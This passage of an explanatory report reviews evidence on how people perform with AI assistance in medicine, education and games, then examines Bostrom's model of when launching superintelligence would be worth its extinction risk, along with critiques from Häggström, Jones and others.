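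The sources helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Doctors who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where none did.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises earlier medical trials that had similar results. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors using AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

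### Where people still add something

In some settings, people and AI do better together than either does alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and the pairs did better than either. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

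The same analysis gave a very different result for a separate experiment, in which people received the AI's advice but could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, they were less accurate than people working alone. Conversation may explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. GPT-4o also made plenty of mistakes for people to correct, and a much stronger model would make fewer.

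Riedl and Weidmann found that working well with AI is partly a separate skill. The people who did best alone were likely to do well with AI too, but the rankings were not the same. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, even though they were no better at solving problems alone. The weakest solvers gained most, which narrowed the performance gap between people by about 59%.

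Another approach is to combine separate opinions, so that no single person has to decide when to trust the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models. The doctors and the AI models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. For example, if three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same mistakes.

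Chess shows how partnerships between people and computers can develop over a longer period. A year after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill in managing the programs.

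Human–computer teams could therefore still beat strong chess programs eight years after the world champion lost to one. Programs have since become far stronger than any human player. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and spend days on a move, almost every game now ends in a draw. A person may still contribute something, but it rarely changes the result.

### What people can do afterwards

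The best-known experiment on learning took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of nearly a thousand students a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Others got a tutor based on the same model, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest used only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without help. Adding the effects reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to the average scores of the group without AI gives these results:

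| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Standard chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64% | 32% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had used only books. The tutor's users thought they had done better, and the chatbot's users did not notice that they had done worse.

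Doctors may lose skills too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

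Professional Go players have improved since AI surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available the next year. Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game.

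Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had improved simply by memorising the program's favourite moves. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice had also improved. So had moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Replies to opponents who had departed from the program's best line had improved too. These tests suggest that the players had learned something general, although the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs.

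### Explanations, practice and ready-made answers

The Go players could study a program's moves between games, but had to choose their own moves in competition. The Polish doctors had an AI pointing out growths while they worked, so they had less need to search for themselves. This difference could explain why the players improved and the doctors got worse, but neither study tested that explanation.

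Research on students partly supports this explanation. In a Stanford University review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to explain material or guide their practice than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

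In one experiment from the review, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more about the topic, both immediately and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better essays only while they had access to the AI. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

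Another study in the review compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students on an online mathematics platform began to spend less time practising text problems than graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests. FutureEd quotes one of the researchers, Rismanchian, who worries that this "cognitive surrender" may extend to writing and science.

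Some evidence doesn't fit this pattern. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those whose chatbot immediately gave the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. Seeing an answer may do little harm if it comes with a good explanation and the student has already tried the problem. Other studies on the timing of help have also had mixed results.

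Feedback may matter for adults as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when people were told whether their decisions were right, and with losses when they were not. Without that feedback, people cannot learn which explanations to trust.

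Making the AI more intelligent would not necessarily help people learn. The chatbot in the Turkish experiment gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the poor exam results. Students did not do especially badly on exam questions that matched practice problems where the chatbot often made its most common kind of mistake. They seem to have learned less because they asked for answers instead of working them out, which a chatbot that was always right would make more tempting.

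*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that students learned no more with the newer ChatGPT-4 than with ChatGPT-3.5. A superintelligence might be a far better teacher because it could work out what each student had misunderstood and keep them interested, but the student would still have to practise. The largest benefits for learning so far have come from ordinary AI systems, and nobody knows how long they last. The review by Walker and colleagues includes no evidence of long-term gains, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that research on AI and well-being rarely considers people's cognitive abilities.

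### What remains for the person

As AI improves, a person who works on the same problem has less to add. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person will be right and the AI wrong in only 0.8% of cases, so even perfect judgement about whom to trust would raise the pair's accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%. In 19.8% of cases, the AI will be right and the person wrong. If the person overruled the AI in one in twenty of these, the pair would do worse than the AI alone.

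A person can contribute more by supplying something the AI lacks. *Networked Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI can be superhuman at a task only if it has all the relevant facts. When it has those facts and reliably finds the best answer, a human expert can't make the answer more accurate. The expert is still useful when the AI lacks access to important evidence, or when someone needs an independent check whose mistakes would differ from the AI's.

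*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which language models and people shared control of two figures in a maze, moving only one figure each turn. When the person's figure was closer to the exit, GPT 5.6 Sol gave the person the first move 82.5% of the time. When it was not, the model always moved its own figure. None of the four models tested gave the person the first move without recommending a direction. The person was useful for being in the right place, while the model did the planning. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, so the result only illustrates what such a partnership might be like.

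People could also choose the goals and check the results. Choosing goals seems the safer role, because what people want depends on them. But people often discover what they want while working on a problem, as a writer may find out what an essay is about by drafting it. Someone who hands over all the work may choose goals with less understanding of what is possible.

Checking AI's work is easy in some fields, such as mathematics, where the proof assistant Lean can do most of the checking. But checking a diagnosis or an economic plan takes knowledge that people usually gain by doing such work themselves. If AI takes over the work, today's experts may be able to check it for a while, but their successors will have had less practice. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the most important open question in the field is whether thinking with AI weakens people's unaided abilities.

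### The proposal for co-superintelligence

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue against building AI that improves itself without human involvement. They propose training AI to do research with people instead, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors. They use "co-superintelligence" to mean AI that helps people gain abilities and knowledge beyond what they have now. They expect collaborative research to be safer and faster, because people could steer it and today's AI is not ready to do all of it alone.

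The proposal is a position paper without experiments, but some evidence suggests that teamwork needs separate training. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 models on tasks they could complete alone and found that they were not necessarily good teammates, with considerable room for improvement in even the best. The models worked with other language models in these tests, so the scores may not show how well they would work with people.

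The claim that joint research would be faster will probably hold only for a while. In a project that takes 100 days, people might spend 10 reading results and making decisions. If AI did the other 90 days' work 100 times faster, the project would take 10.9 days, compared with one day if AI did everything at that speed. A company that left people out would be almost eleven times faster than one that kept them in, and competition would push others to leave them out too. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. Keeping people involved may still be worth the delay for safety, but it would probably take an agreement or a law to make all developers accept the delay.

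A deeper objection is that AI helps people without enhancing them when they cannot follow its reasoning. A king with brilliant ministers may rule well without being any wiser than other people. Erler and Müller accept that this often doesn't matter. Their example is Theodore, who wants a good pension but has no interest in learning about investment, so he can reasonably leave the decisions to an adviser. They are less comfortable with someone who leaves serious moral choices to an AI and can only repeat its reasons when asked to justify them, because such a person has failed to develop an important part of themselves.

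One possible reply is the extended mind thesis, the view that an external object can be part of a person's mind. According to the philosopher Andy Clark, the object must be reliably available and easy to consult, and the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically. A superintelligent adviser on a phone could meet these conditions, and its reasoning would then count as partly the user's own. But the thesis is controversial, and automatic acceptance is risky, as in the case of the doctors who gave up correct answers because a source seemed to support the AI.

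An AI could also act as a "Socratic" adviser, asking questions that help people reason better for themselves. Erler and Müller think this kind of adviser avoids much of the objection. However, it would work only for reasoning that people can follow. Beyond that, a superintelligence could offer a simplified account, but people would have to trust that it had left out nothing important.

Go players show that people can learn from a machine they cannot match. They play better than any previous generation, even without the program's help, which makes them more capable by the strictest of the three standards. But Scientific American notes that they may not have improved enough to beat the programs consistently. This kind of learning can enrich people's lives and work, but it does not let them keep up with AI, which is what Musk wants brain implants to do.

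## How much risk the benefits could justify: Bostrom's timing model

Even people who believe that superintelligence would cure every disease may oppose building it, because it might also kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect that outcome and want a worldwide ban. Others would oppose building it even at a far smaller risk, such as one chance in ten. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how large the risk could be before people alive today would expect to live longer without the technology. The resulting figure is very high, which shocked some readers because Bostrom had long been a leading voice on the danger of extinction.

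Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with advanced heart disease faces a small risk of death each day that adds up over time. An operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but may give the patient many more years. He thinks humanity is in the patient's position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

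### The break-even risk

The simplest version of the model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it. If it cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate of *m* a year, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years, or about 1,400 years in this case.

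Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the value of a year of life before and after. A life without superintelligence is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀ on average, and a life after a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which means

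*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The result depends heavily on how much longer and better life becomes:

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Break-even risk, same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that describing it as an acceptable risk could be highly misleading. The calculation treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40, but few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

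### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch while researchers made it safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now gives each person a 50% chance of a very long life. A year later, the risk would be 45% and the average person would have a 97.5% chance of still being alive. Waiting that year would be worthwhile because it would raise the average person's chance of a very long life to 53.6% (0.975 × 0.55).

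Each further year reduces the risk by less, while people keep dying at the same rate. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − *g*) if research removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year. With *g* at 10%, *p*\* is 18.6%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Even after the best delay, the launch would therefore have almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

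The best delays for some other cases are:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The top right corner of the paper's table lists 14.3 years, but a commenter noticed that the paper's formula gives 31.4. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Waiting is often pointless if progress is very slow, and further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

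Bostrom then adds discounting, giving less weight to years further in the future. At a rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, and the break-even risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

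A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life were twice as good, the 29-year wait would disappear again. But with a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, no improvement in the quality of life, however large, would make it best to launch while the risk was above 34%, because a better future also gives people more reason to make sure they reach it.

The results also depend on a person's own chance of dying. In the model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. For that person, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. More than half of 80-year-olds will die in that time. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict between the interests of young and old, and argues that giving priority to the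 worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Fast development and then a pause

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. Together, the two fast periods cut the risk by almost half.

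Under these assumptions it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. If developers could speed up the work as much as they liked, the best plan would be to build AGI at once and then pause for 16 months.

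The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. If the burst did not come, hurrying would have lost years of useful preparation. It also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom favours a pause by the leading developer, which would end when a rival caught up, but he notes that any current lead is a few months. A 16-month pause would probably need an agreement between companies or governments.

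He lists many ways such an agreement could go wrong. Countries might cheat or move the work into secret military projects, a temporary ban might become permanent, and better chips might accumulate, making progress explosive when it resumed. One LessWrong commenter replied that several of these describe a failed pause and do not show that a successful one would do harm. The objection is fair, but governments deciding whether to attempt a pause still have to consider how likely it is to fail.

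### Counting people who do not exist yet

In all these calculations, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally and whether we live in a simulation.

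His earlier work shows how much the choice matters. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that safety matters far more than speed because galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years. Delaying AI by a decade to make it safer would be trivial by comparison.

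On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first, and individual deaths matter much less. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, the initial AI risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year. The timing formula then gives a best delay of about 38 years instead of 9.4, with the launch going ahead when the AI risk is just under 1%.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the delay before launch much longer. A LessWrong commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect those generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. That would lower the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%, and people would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

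Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible moral outlook and is worth studying separately. Another commenter objected that, under this view, every past generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than about all possible future people. The commenter agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not caring whether those generations exist.

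In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, is less forgiving. He says Bostrom has made it easy to disown the reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late. Bostrom's paper states its limits clearly, including in its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. But the surgery comparison is easier to remember, and Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might well quote the paper without its limits.

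### How much risk could extra wealth justify?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice in which the main benefit is wealth. He asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by about 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year it runs.

If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best plan is to run the AI for about 40 years. People end up more than 50 times richer if they survive, but they have a one-in-three chance of not surviving. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* quotes Jones calling this result surprising. It adds that if the yearly risk were twice as high, the best plan would be never to run the AI.

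A simple rule explains both results. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing all future life, so it is worthwhile while *v* is below 10 (10% divided by 1%). Because *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption, if it is about 6 today, it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. If the risk were 2% a year, the limit would be 5, which is already below today's value of about 6.

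The logarithm is crucial here. In the section on aid, ρ measured how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and the logarithm is the case where ρ is 1. The same rule gives very different answers for higher values:

| ρ | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.26 | 13 | 3.7-fold | 12% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

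Layard and colleagues estimated the middle value from surveys of life satisfaction. Jones likewise finds that people should be far more cautious when ρ is 2 or more, because further wealth then adds little to their well-being but they could still lose their lives.

If AI also reduces death rates, people in Jones's model should accept much more risk, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption. According to Thompson's summary, explosive growth is worth the danger only if ρ is close to 1 or people expect to live much longer, so the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on medicine. Thompson also reports that Jones estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of economic output each year on reducing catastrophic AI risk.

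### Does the model assume the benefit it needs?

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing, and several LessWrong commenters complained that this assumption settles the answer in advance. He agreed that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to make the point that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous.

If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the average would be 176 years. The break-even risk would still be 77%, because even a small chance of such a long life raises the average so much. With a 3% discount rate, however, the break-even risk would be only 7%. A reader who doubts the medical forecast and cares somewhat less about distant centuries can therefore use Bostrom's formula to reject most of the risks in his tables.

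The model's timing is also optimistic, because the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom doubts that AI slightly below AGI would reduce deaths quickly, partly because new treatments must pass long clinical trials. Those trials would also delay treatments invented by a superintelligence, as they have delayed rentosertib, unless the superintelligence found a way to shorten the trials. If treatments for ageing took ten years to arrive, about 22% of people would die before then at the model's death rate.

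The treatments also might not reach everyone. One commenter noted that if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average lifespan would hardly change. Another pointed out that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever.

### Accepting a risk for other people

The surgery analogy fails in one important respect. Unlike a patient, who risks their own life and can refuse the operation, the people who launch a superintelligence would risk everyone's lives, including those of people who had refused.

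Häggström argues that developers should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he considers too strict. He finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

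The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that the model ignores much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that the paper discusses concern for children, which favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, which favours hurrying. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis. On consent, he said one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects the actual decision will not be made in a fully legitimate way.

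That expectation makes developers' attitudes more important. Jones warns that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. An earlier model of the same choice, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more, according to the model, because they would gain from success and would not count the future generations who would never exist if deployment failed.

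But a ban would also impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure ageing, many people would die waiting, and they might have chosen to take the chance. Some commenters answered that withholding a possible cure is not the same as causing a death. Many people accept this distinction, and would not blame a scientist who retired a year before discovering a cure. The distinction is less convincing when a government forces the scientist to stop working.

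### Could narrower AI deliver most of the benefits?

People would not have to choose between superintelligence and early death if weaker AI could provide the same cures. A LessWrong commenter called the choice Bostrom presents a false dichotomy, arguing that technology can bring very ambitious benefits without the autonomy and broad generality that people associate with superintelligence. Wood holds a similar view, as the first section described.

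So do some backers of a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. The organisers wrote in the preamble that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so they did not regard the ban as a rejection of AI's benefits. The requirement for public support would partly provide the consent that Häggström wants.

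Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, makes the fuller case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that tools without this combination could provide most of what people want. AlphaFold and the AI models that forecast hurricanes, for example, have brought large benefits without being able to pursue goals of their own.

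How much this alternative weakens the case for superintelligence depends on how long it would take. Suppose weaker AI would eventually produce the same treatments for ageing with no risk of extinction. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching a superintelligence now would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below

- 21%, if weaker AI took 10 years
- 38%, if it took 20 years
- 69%, if it took 50 years

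These limits are far below 97%, though still high for anyone who cares about future generations. Bostrom agrees that medical progress from weaker AI would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk could be very small. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such progress is.

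The best argument against relying on narrow AI is that general systems now make many of the leading discoveries. General-purpose models produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, and Claude found the ART enzyme system during a detour from its main search. A tool built for one task cannot easily follow an unexpected clue into another field. If curing ageing requires thousands of such detours, banning general systems could delay a cure by decades.

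This argument counts against relying only on narrow tools, but it does not show that anyone needs a superintelligence. The systems behind the discoveries of 2026 are general but still well short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, so a ban on superintelligence alone would allow people to keep using them. The limit would be hard to enforce, because a system that can do original research in mathematics can also help design its successor, and there is no agreed test for when a general system has become too capable.

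Staying below superintelligence would not remove the danger of misuse either, if weaker AI still sped up biology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic problem is how much power a technology gives people, whether or not the AI obeys them. A model of the human body good enough to replace clinical trials might also help someone design a deadlier virus, so its owners would have to control access for as long as medicine depended on it.
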